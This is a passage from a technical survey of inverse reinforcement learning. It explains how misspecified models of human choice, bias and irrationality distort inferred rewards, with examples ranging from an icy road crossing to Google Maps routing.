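A person can also fail to choose an option because they didn't notice it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

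Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred how much the person disliked lava and wasting time. The table gives the robot's average loss relative to that of a robot that knew the right set of options.

| Where the best route is | How the robot's assumed set differs from the real one | Average loss |
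|---|---|---|
| In both sets | It leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| In both sets | It adds some options | −0.04 |
| In both sets | It does both | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | It adds some options | 0.23 |
| Only in the robot's set | It does both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other because exchanging the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain if the person would choose the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

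In the last row, the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person can choose only between two long routes through lava and takes the slightly less bad one. If the robot assumes that every alternative was shorter and crossed less lava, it concludes that the person enjoys lava and long journeys. The largest loss in this row was 24.7.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This is sensible on average, but the peanut error comes from assuming an option that the shopper never considered.

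### Attraction to the risk and harm to others

If walkers value a fall at +40, nearly all of them cross, and about 100 in every 1,000 fall. The estimate D = −40 correctly describes their preferences, but it does not measure injury, so a council that treated D as medical harm would wrongly conclude that the ice is good for people.

Ignorance alone can't produce a negative estimate, because ignorant walkers behave as if D were zero. People who seek the risk will also accept a longer walk to take it. If the icy route took five minutes instead of one, 88.1% of them would still choose it, compared with 11.9% of ignorant walkers. In a mixed population where half the walkers dread a fall (−40) and half enjoy it (+40), the estimate of D is 18, which is wrong for both groups.

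When the harm falls on someone else, an agent's choices depend only on how much the agent cares about that person. Suppose walkers who slip are unhurt but knock over a passer-by, who suffers a harm of 40. The estimated harm is 0 if the walkers ignore this, and 10 if they give it a quarter of its weight. Both estimates are correct for the walkers' own preferences, so to measure the harm to passers-by, the council would have to record the passers-by rather than collect more data on the walkers' choices.

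### Which departures are harmless

Some wrong estimates still lead to the right decision. At a p of 0.1, the detour is the better route for any D above 20, so a robot guide that estimates D at 30 behaves just as it would at 40. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which departures from three common choice models are harmless. They assume unlimited data and let the reward depend in any way on the state, the action and the next state.

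An inferred reward can be judged by two standards. The weaker one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank every policy in the same order as the true reward does. Two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

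| Assumed choice model | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | None | None; the ranking isn't identified even if the model is right |
| Logit rule with ordinary optimal values, as in Bayesian IRL | Any behaviour that gives every action some probability and makes the optimal actions the most likely ones in each state | Only a wrong noise scale |
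| Maximum causal entropy | Behaviour that the model would produce from some other reward with the same optimal policies | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

The entries for the logit rule and maximum causal entropy are necessary and sufficient, so anything not listed can lead to a wrong answer for some reward.

The first entry for the logit rule makes the rule look better than it is. If 40% of walkers don't know about the ice, 57.6% of all choices are still detours, so the estimate of D is 23 and the guide still chooses correctly. But the guide is only sure to choose correctly in the recorded environment. If sand on the road cuts p to 0.06, the detour is still better for people whose D is 40, but a guide with an estimate of 23 will lead them across the ice.

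A wrong noise scale is harmless when it rescales every penalty equally, but the analyst at the crossing had fixed the penalty for walking at 1 per minute, so only the penalty for falling could change, and its estimate for careless walkers was 30. If the analyst had estimated both penalties, from a log that included detours of different lengths, the results would have been 0.5 per minute of walking and 20 per fall. Both numbers are half their real values, so a fall would still be as bad as 40 minutes of walking. Villin and colleagues also treat a wrong noise scale as a rescaled reward. They show that the expert then falls short of the behaviour the learner assumes to be best by an amount that grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch causes only a small shortfall.

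Skalse and Abate prove that if redistribution never changes a model's predicted behaviour, inference with that model cannot tolerate any error in the dynamics, even by the weaker standard. If potential shaping never changes the predicted behaviour, inference with that model cannot tolerate any error in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. All three models meet both conditions.

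These results require exactly the same optimal policies for every possible reward, and may not hold if the analyst can rule some rewards out. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

### Arbitrarily small errors

The 2023 theorems treat a slightly wrong reward the same as a completely wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. To compare two rewards, they remove the effects of shaping and redistribution from each, scale both to the same size and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

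An agent's reward can be far from the inferred one by this measure, even when its behaviour is very close to what the model predicts. Skalse and Abate prove that if predicted behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as it does under the logit rule and maximum causal entropy, then no bound on the policy error, however small, guarantees a distance below 1 between the two rewards.

If an agent is nearly indifferent, a tiny error in the choice model could make it appear to have the opposite preference. For example, a walker takes the detour 50.2% of the time if it is better for them by 0.01 minutes, and 49.8% of the time if it is worse by 0.01 minutes. Requiring rewards to have some fixed size doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of terms that affect no choices.

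Two further theorems show that no error in the discount factor or the dynamics is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. Skalse and Abate illustrate the discount factor case with an agent that can go from a first state to a third either directly or through a second. Adding β₁x to the reward for entering the second state and subtracting x from the reward for leaving it is potential shaping for an agent with discount factor β₁, so it changes none of that agent's choices. For an agent with discount factor β₂, the two changes add up to (β₁ − β₂)x. If β₁ is 0.95, β₂ is 0.94 and x is 1,000, the route through the second state gains 10 units, which could easily reverse the agent's choice.

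A similar example at the crossing shows the effect of wrong dynamics. If p is 0.1, a total penalty of 5 minutes for crossing fits a walker with a D of 40 who also spends one minute walking. It also fits a walker with a D of 1,000 for whom the pleasure of being on the ice is worth 95 minutes. If p is really 0.11, the first walker's penalty rises to 5.4 and the second's to 15. An error of one percentage point in p therefore matters a great deal if the second kind of reward is possible.

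Few people like ice that much, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is a worst-case one, so a single strange pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Restricting the candidate rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward remains among them. For example, if only time and falls matter, mistaking a p of 0.11 for 0.1 changes the estimate of D by only about a tenth.

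### Good predictions and wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans argue that checking a model's predictions isn't enough to catch these errors, because IRL fits the model to actions, and the data never include values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed choice model is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

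Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if small mistakes about how people pursue goals make it wrong on two days, the first model fits the data better. The first model then fails when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, for example, it predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring work.

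One objection is that the correct model would do better with more detailed data, because people who work towards a goal do the boring parts differently from people who enjoy them. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they note that in language modelling, models that ignored the tree structure linguists use to describe sentences and predicted each word from the preceding ones did better than models built around that structure.

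Steinhardt and Evans also argue that predicting every counterfactual correctly would not be enough to identify what someone values. Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations. Most people would still hesitate to say that he values smoking, and would not want an AI assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. They base that judgement on what they know about addiction, which standard IRL doesn't include. Someone who thinks preferences are just dispositions to choose could reply that Bob does value smoking. That disagreement is about what "value" means, so more data on Bob's choices wouldn't settle it.

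*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a similar gap in a video recommender. Each day, the recommender picked one of 1,000 videos for a user. The videos differed in how well they matched the user's preferences and how well their tricks, such as cliffhangers, matched the user's weaknesses. Both kinds of match were equally effective at getting the user to watch to the end, but only a match with preferences made watching worthwhile.

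In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a recommender that knew everything about the users and tried to keep them watching got them to finish 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average value of −2.4. A recommender that chose what users would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, but the average value was about +3. The size of the gap depends on the formulas chosen for the simulation, which also assumes that giving in to a weakness has no value. The simulation does show that a recommender can know users' behaviour accurately and still leave them worse off.

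### Bounds on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that the worst case is bad, because for any log of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they can construct an agent whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model but whose reward is very different from the inferred one. But this agent behaves strangely at exactly the actions in the log, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

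They then prove that more ordinary errors have limited effects. If θ is the set of reward weights, the expected squared error in θ is at most

(2/c) × (average divergence between the real policy and the assumed one).

The KL divergence is the average log of the ratio between the real and assumed probabilities of the actions agents take. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the weights change. The theorem requires c to be above zero for both the real policy and the assumed one, a condition called strong log-concavity. Informally, this means an action that becomes less likely as a weight rises can't become more likely again as the weight rises further.

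For the careless walkers, if we know that D is between 0 and 60, the divergence is 0.083 and c is about 0.00018. The bound is then valid but loose, allowing an error of up to 31 minutes in D when the real error is 10. The theorem doesn't apply to the ignorant walkers, because their choices don't depend on D, so the curve is flat and c is zero.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from false beliefs about the dynamics. Their bound is

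2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ/(1 − β)²,

where Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a β of 0.9, mistaking a probability of 0.100 for 0.105 gives a bound of 4. For comparison, the divergence is only 1.5 when a model expects 88.1% detours and the real share is 11.9%. For a discount factor that is wrong by |β₁ − β₂|, the bound has the same form, with (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) below the line.

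Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than these bounds. In simulated grids, when agents underestimated the chance of slipping or looked too little ahead, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. They trained a program to imitate these players and tried a series of assumed models, ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the human play, the better the estimate of where the players were trying to land.

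Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' error measure because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the log best, and to the lack of evidence that strong log-concavity usually holds. In both of Hong and colleagues' settings, however, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. This leaves few candidate rewards and excludes most of the strange pairs behind the pessimistic theorems. Small errors in the choice model are therefore much less worrying when the analyst has good reason to assume a simple reward than when the reward could be almost anything.

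### When irrational behaviour is more informative

As we saw, walkers who sometimes make the worse choice reveal more than perfect optimisers do. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that systematic biases can help in the same way if the analyst knows about them.

In one simulation, a driver merges between two other cars. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead do much the same thing whether they care a lot or a little about speed, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about that preference. Among drivers who plan only three steps ahead, those who care strongly about speed go off the road to overtake, while the others merge normally. There were four possible rewards, so identifying the right one with certainty would provide log 4, or 1.39 nats, of information. The short-sighted drivers' behaviour provided 0.70 nats and the far-sighted drivers' behaviour provided 0.004.

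Chan and colleagues found the same effect outside driving. In 20 small random environments, they tried eight departures from rational choice, including optimism, an illusion of control and several forms of short-sightedness. All except a distorted perception of gains and losses made inference more accurate, at some strength, than it was with perfectly rational agents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites other studies in which observing uncertain people, or modelling their mistakes explicitly, improved the inferred reward.

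The benefit disappears when the model of the bias is wrong. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as merely noisy, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In an icy grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away, a short-sighted agent went for the small reward because it couldn't see as far as the larger one. Using the noisy-rational model, they inferred that the two rewards were about equally good.

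An approximate model of an agent's bias was often enough. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually worked better than treating the agent's errors as noise, and so did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. But Chan and colleagues knew which type of bias each agent had, because they had programmed it.

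## Models of imperfect agents and whether they can be learned

An analyst who knows how agents tend to err can build those errors into the choice model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

A hyperbolic discounter divides a reward that is d days away by 1 + k × d, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. When the 30th day comes, it takes the $100 instead.

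A *naive* agent doesn't foresee such changes of mind, whereas a *sophisticated* one predicts its own later choices correctly. Suppose both like a vegetarian café best. The naive agent takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. The sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

The unknowns are the agent's reward for each restaurant, its beliefs about which ones are open, its type, its k and its noise scale. The program tries every combination on a grid of values and calculates how probable the observed path is under each, so it works like Bayesian IRL with more candidates.

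Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges. In one test, 50 people saw an agent end up at a doughnut shop on two trips and at the café on a third. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The program put the probability that the agent prefers the café at 59%, and 54% of the judges chose the café. With only 50 judges, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split.

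The judges' explanations also depended on what they knew about the agent. In another test, 120 people were told that the agent knew the area and had favoured the café before, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Another 71 people, who weren't told this, more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences, for instance that the agent didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop. The program's three highest-ranked explanations were the same as theirs. These tests show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not whether they are correct, because the agent was a drawing on a map and had no real preferences to check them against.

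### Rational inattention

Walkers may know that a road is sometimes icy but not look closely every morning, because looking takes effort. Models of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims pioneered, assume that agents choose how carefully to look by weighing the effort against the benefit of better decisions. The agents then act as well as they can on what they notice.

Suppose the crossing is icy on half of all mornings and the log records which ones. It is icy on 20% of the mornings when walkers cross and 80% of the mornings when they take the detour. Let h be the expected harm, in minutes, of crossing on an icy morning. Crossing saves two minutes, so it was the right decision on average only if 0.2 × h is at most 2. The detour was right on average only if 0.8 × h is at least 2, so h is between 2.5 and 10. This calculation needs no logit rule or noise scale, but it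 gives a range instead of a single number. If the percentages were swapped, h would have to be both at most 2.5 and at least 10, so no value could explain the log.

A further condition is that swapping an agent's ways of paying attention between situations must not increase its total reward. For example, if a fall would do more harm at one road than at another, walkers shouldn't look less carefully at the first.

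In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) applied both conditions to about 140,000 videos. They treated everyone who watched and commented on a category of videos as a single agent. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action was one of six combinations of comment volume and like-dislike balance after two days, numbered from few comments with a negative balance to many with a positive one.

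Ten of the 18 categories, containing 90% of the videos, passed the test, which allowed any cost of attention. The other eight narrowly failed. With the standard cost, based on Shannon's measure of information, only two categories passed exactly, though all ten came close. A reward of zero for everything satisfies both conditions as written, so the test must rely on a further requirement to exclude it.

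Hoiles and colleagues report that the fitted rewards predicted commenting with 83% accuracy. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within two places, on the list of six actions, of the most typical action in new data. Of the 18 predictions, 15 met this standard and five were exactly right. Always guessing the fourth action would have met it in 17 cases, so the 83% figure is poor evidence that the model predicts well.

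Without attention costs, all 18 categories passed, but the mean squared prediction error rose from 2.45 to 3.85. The conclusion that users prefer to comment on popular videos is less secure, because a video with more viewers would get more comments even if nobody cared about its popularity.

### Why behaviour cannot separate planning from preferences

These models depend on the analyst choosing the right flaws to include. Learning the flaws from the log would be better, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify them.

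An agent can be described by its reward and its *planner*, the rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes the agent's beliefs, biases and noise. An analyst can observe the policy but not the reward or the planner. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, because for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy.

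Three walkers would all take the detour at the icy crossing when p is 0.1. The first has a D of 40 and chooses rationally. The second has the opposite reward and always chooses the worst option by that reward. The third has no preferences and acts from habit.

| Planner | Value of crossing | Value of the detour | Walker's choice | Best route for a guide that adopts the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
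| Takes the action with the highest value | −5 | −3 | Detour | Detour |
| Takes the action with the lowest value | +5 | +3 | Detour | Cross |
| Takes the detour whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Detour | Either |

Changing the environment doesn't help. With the handrail that cuts p to 0.01, crossing is worth −1.4 to the first walker and +1.4 to the second, so both start to cross. A walker who always takes the detour would not cross, but a habit can also specify an action for every situation, including crossing when there is a handrail. By contrast, observing agents under several dynamics can often remove the ambiguity from potential shaping.

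Occasional mistakes don't help either, because under the logit rule, reversing the signs of both the reward and σ leaves every choice probability unchanged. IRL methods exclude this possibility by assuming that σ is positive, meaning that people are more likely to do what is better for them. This assumption is very reasonable, but it isn't inferred from the recorded behaviour.

The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this result with physics. If two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability, and either works for making predictions. With preferences the difference matters, because a guide that adopted the second walker's supposed reward would lead people onto the ice. A robot can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy, there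 is a reward under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than the program for the pair.
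2. A short addition to the policy's program gives the habit with no reward. The addition tells the planner to follow this policy whatever the reward is.
3. Another short addition gives an agent that earns 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Two minus signs turn this into an agent that minimises the opposite reward.
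4. Each of these empty explanations is therefore almost as short as the shortest one possible.

Negating both the true planner and the true reward also yields the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity cannot reliably distinguish what people want from what they want to avoid.

How much longer "slightly longer" is depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that represents the true explanation by a single character, so the proof assumes one in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Even short operations may matter, because if every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a difference of ten bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as the other. That difference in probability would come from the length of the code for minus signs, not from evidence about people.

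Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much more complex than the empty ones. Unlike the four steps above, this is a conjecture. A full account of human bias would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects the price people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A satisfactory explanation would have to settle these questions, which can't be done from the policy alone. If the conjecture is wrong, the true explanation may be about as simple as the empty ones, but simplicity would still give no strong reason to choose it.

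Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time doesn't exclude the habit, which runs as fast as the policy. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours explanations with no reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex excludes the three standard empty explanations but allows mixtures of them, such as a habit in some situations and an invented reward in others.

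### Partial assumptions and other evidence

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a small set from which an analyst could infer the rest.

An observer can assume that agents improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers agents whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer can identify the best action nearly as fast as the agent does, by predicting that the agent's latest action is the best. But no method can always recover how much better that action is than the alternatives. At the crossing, walkers who learn about the ice will end up taking the detour whether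 D is 40 or 400. If the agent instead settles into the logit rule with a known noise scale, an observer can recover the sizes of the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the agent takes each action.

Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions can also help identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he does. The call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites in this hand.

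If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to find out what she wants. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low, she wants to lose. Reading the code this way requires knowing what its variables represent, which is much harder to work out for a human brain.

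We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, since she would then fold a winning hand if she wanted to lose. This test requires assuming that she acts on her wishes.

### An experiment in learning biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn an agent's planner. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because an agent that consistently minimised the opposite reward would behave identically, so they tried adding one of two further assumptions.

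In one method, a network learns to predict the agent's behaviour in tasks where the analyst knows the reward. The analyst then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the agent's behaviour in other tasks. Reddy and colleagues used known rewards in a similar way to learn what Lunar Lander players believed, but the network in this method could learn any kind of flaw.

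The other method assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then the algorithm adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real agent's behaviour.

The experiment used 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six kinds of simulated agent produced the behaviour. One was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, and two were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each kind also had a noisy version that followed the logit rule. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. The method that needed known rewards was given them for 7,000 of these. The table shows the reward a planner could earn using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

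| How the method models the agent | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to follow the logit rule | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. For the optimal agent, the exact planner earned 98.1%, and the two learning methods earned 86–89%. This conclusion holds for agents without noise, whose biases did little harm to the exact planner. With noisy agents, the exact planner did badly because it treated random moves as deliberate. An analyst could fix much of that by estimating a noise scale, without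 learning any biases. But learning biases did help with noisy hyperbolic discounters. The method with known rewards earned about 99% on them, compared with 74–77% for the network that assumed the logit rule.

Without the initial training on optimal agents, the algorithm predicted the optimal agent's moves better than any other method, getting 72% right in new grids with different walls, compared with at most 64% for the others. But its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. With nothing to keep the planner close to optimal, the algorithm found a combination of planner and reward that explained the behaviour well, but the reward was almost unrelated to the agent's actual reward, as we would expect from the impossibility result.

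Shah and colleagues note that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which would make the shared-planner assumption much less realistic for people than for simulated agents.

### Learning from failed demonstrations

An analyst can mark some of an agent's attempts as failures instead of modelling why the agent fails. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson proposed this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), noting that people who learn by trial and error produce many failures.

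Their method extends maximum causal entropy IRL. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, it matches the feature counts of the successful demonstrations and also favours policies whose features differ from those of the failures. It relies mainly on the successes at first and more on the failures later. If all the successful walks in a log avoid both the ice and a lawn, the successes don't show whether the walkers needed to avoid the ice, the lawn or both. A few failed walks across the ice suggest that the ice matters. In tests on simulated and real robots, the method learned faster and generalised better than the original, especially when there were few successes.

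*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses failures to rule out rewards. At the crossing, if p is 0.1 and someone marks a decision to cross as a mistake, D must be above 20. *Learning from Failures* (2025) extends this approach to language models to reconstruct the reward behind their training on human feedback.

All of this depends on what the labels mean. With the handrail, crossing is the right decision for a walker with a D of 40, but one crossing in a hundred still ends in a fall. Those crossings have the same route and walking time as the successful ones, so if an observer labels them as failures, the method has to both imitate and avoid the same behaviour. Someone has to judge whether the decision was bad or the walker was unlucky, which requires some idea of what the walker wanted.

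*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) and later work describe several other ways to use imperfect demonstrations. Each needs different information about the demonstrators:

| Approach | What the analyst must know about the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Matching successes and avoiding failures | Which ones succeeded and which failed; the reward must also be a weighted sum of known features |
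| Learning from failed attempts alone | That they failed, and whether each went too far or not far enough |
| Filtering out bad demonstrations | That most of them come from experts |
| Learning from ranked demonstrations | Which ones are better than which others |
| Finding all feasible rewards | The most that each demonstrator could fall short of optimal |

### Feasible rewards without an optimal demonstrator

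In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) developed the approach in the last row. For each demonstrator, the analyst supplies an upper bound ε on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method finds every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. It doesn't claim to identify which of these is the agent's reward.

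Suppose a careful walker crosses the ice on one morning in ten and a hasty one on nine in ten. The true D is 40 and p is 0.1, so crossing is on average two minutes worse than the detour. Compared with always taking the detour, the careful walker loses an average of 0.2 minutes a day and the hasty walker loses 1.8. An analyst doesn't know D or these losses, but has reliable information that the careful walker loses at most 0.25 minutes a day and the hasty one at most 2. Given these bounds, the careful walker's choices imply that D is between 17 and 45, and the hasty walker's imply that it is at most 42. Together they put D between 17 and 42, although neither walker behaves optimally and the analyst has assumed nothing about why they make mistakes.

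Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that if the bounds are small and some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the optimal behaviour, the set approaches the rewards under which that behaviour is optimal. The set can also approach these rewards when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, but then every seriously wrong reward must conflict with at least one demonstrator's bound. This requires tight bounds and demonstrators that cover enough different situations.

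Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as short cuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The optimal behaviour under the inferred reward fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by only 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to frequent behaviour and most demonstrators missed any given portal.

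They also adapted the method to a language model that learned to use five arithmetic tools from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one. With all five demonstrators, the trained model rated a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, the rate was 70%, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

The feasible set always contains useless rewards, such as one that assigns the same number to every action and so makes all policies equally good. To select a useful reward, the analyst must also supply a baseline policy that is much worse than the demonstrators'. The method then picks the reward under which the demonstrators outperform the baseline by the most on average. For a language model, the baseline can be the model before training.

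The bounds are the normative assumption in this approach. If they are loose enough, every reward is feasible, including the opposite of the true one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may not know the right bounds, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. But a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward without any visible conflict in the log. For example, if the analyst at the crossing thought that the hasty walker lost at most one minute a day, the method would wrongly put D between 17 and 31.

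## Applications and tests of their predictions

Researchers with real logs have no record of how much a driver or patient minds a bad outcome, so they usually judge a recovered reward by its predictions. The easier test is to predict a part of the log that was held back. All four rewards in the handrail example would pass this test, because their predictions differ only once the council installs the handrail. In large applications, researchers usually report how well they fit held-back behaviour, and tests under a real change are much rarer.

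### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) describe what is, to their knowledge, the largest published use of IRL in a real-world setting. Their log covers two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation mode. They trained and tested on trips from different dates, with 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are the turns between them.

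The dynamics are simple, because a left turn leads to the street on the left. The model assumes that travellers know the roads and the predicted travel times, and that they weigh time against distance, surface, speed limit and type of road. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, which probably excluded many trips by people who got lost. Navigation mode gives directions, so some recorded choices may reflect trust in the app rather than a preference for the route.

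Learning a reward has a practical advantage over copying behaviour here, because the same reward for each connection can be used for every destination, while a policy needs separate turn probabilities for each one. An ordinary route-finding program can then search for the route with the highest total reward, including for trips that nobody in the log made.

The algorithm, *Receding Horizon Inverse Planning* (RHIP), uses the soft Bellman equations for a fixed number of steps, then assumes the single best route. With no soft steps, it becomes a method that requires the recorded route to score better than all others. With one step it becomes Bayesian IRL, and with unlimited steps maximum entropy. RHIP matched the most routes with ten steps, and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The table gives results for nine metropolitan areas, where "overlap" is the road common to the predicted and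 recorded routes as a share of all the road that either uses.

| How the route is chosen | Driving: exact match | Driving: overlap | Two-wheelers: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest predicted route | 40.3% | 65.7% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% | 44.8% |
| Maximum entropy, weighted sum of features | 45.2% | 69.4% | 49.1% |
| Maximum entropy, neural network plus one parameter per connection | 50.1% | 70.6% | 54.9% |
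| RHIP with the same reward | 50.3% | 70.9% | 55.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report that RHIP raised the worldwide rate of exact matches for driving from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 16%. The improvement for mopeds and scooters was 24%, but the data covered only some regions. Both figures measure agreement with what people did, so they don't show that the new routes are better for anyone.

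The form of the reward mattered far more than the algorithm. Nearly every one of the model's 360 million parameters applies to just one connection in the road network. In Nottingham, for example, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, but nobody ever closed the gate and drivers used the road, so the model learned to give it a higher reward. This corrected the map's error, but the parameter reflects only that people drive that way. If somebody started locking the gate, the model would keep routing drivers along the road until new trips came in.

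A reward can match more recorded routes exactly and still be a worse model of choice. When Barnes and colleagues used only the per-connection parameters with maximum entropy, exact matches for driving were 49.2%, compared with 45.2% for the weighted sum of features. But the average log-probability of the recorded routes fell from −4.4 to −26.7, because the probabilities for routes other than the most likely one were much less accurate.

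They came closest to testing under changed conditions when they applied the reward learned in one region to another. Accuracy dropped, which they attribute to local preferences. The same features may also mean different things in different places. For example, an unpaved road is a smaller problem where it seldom rains.

### Taxis and driving style

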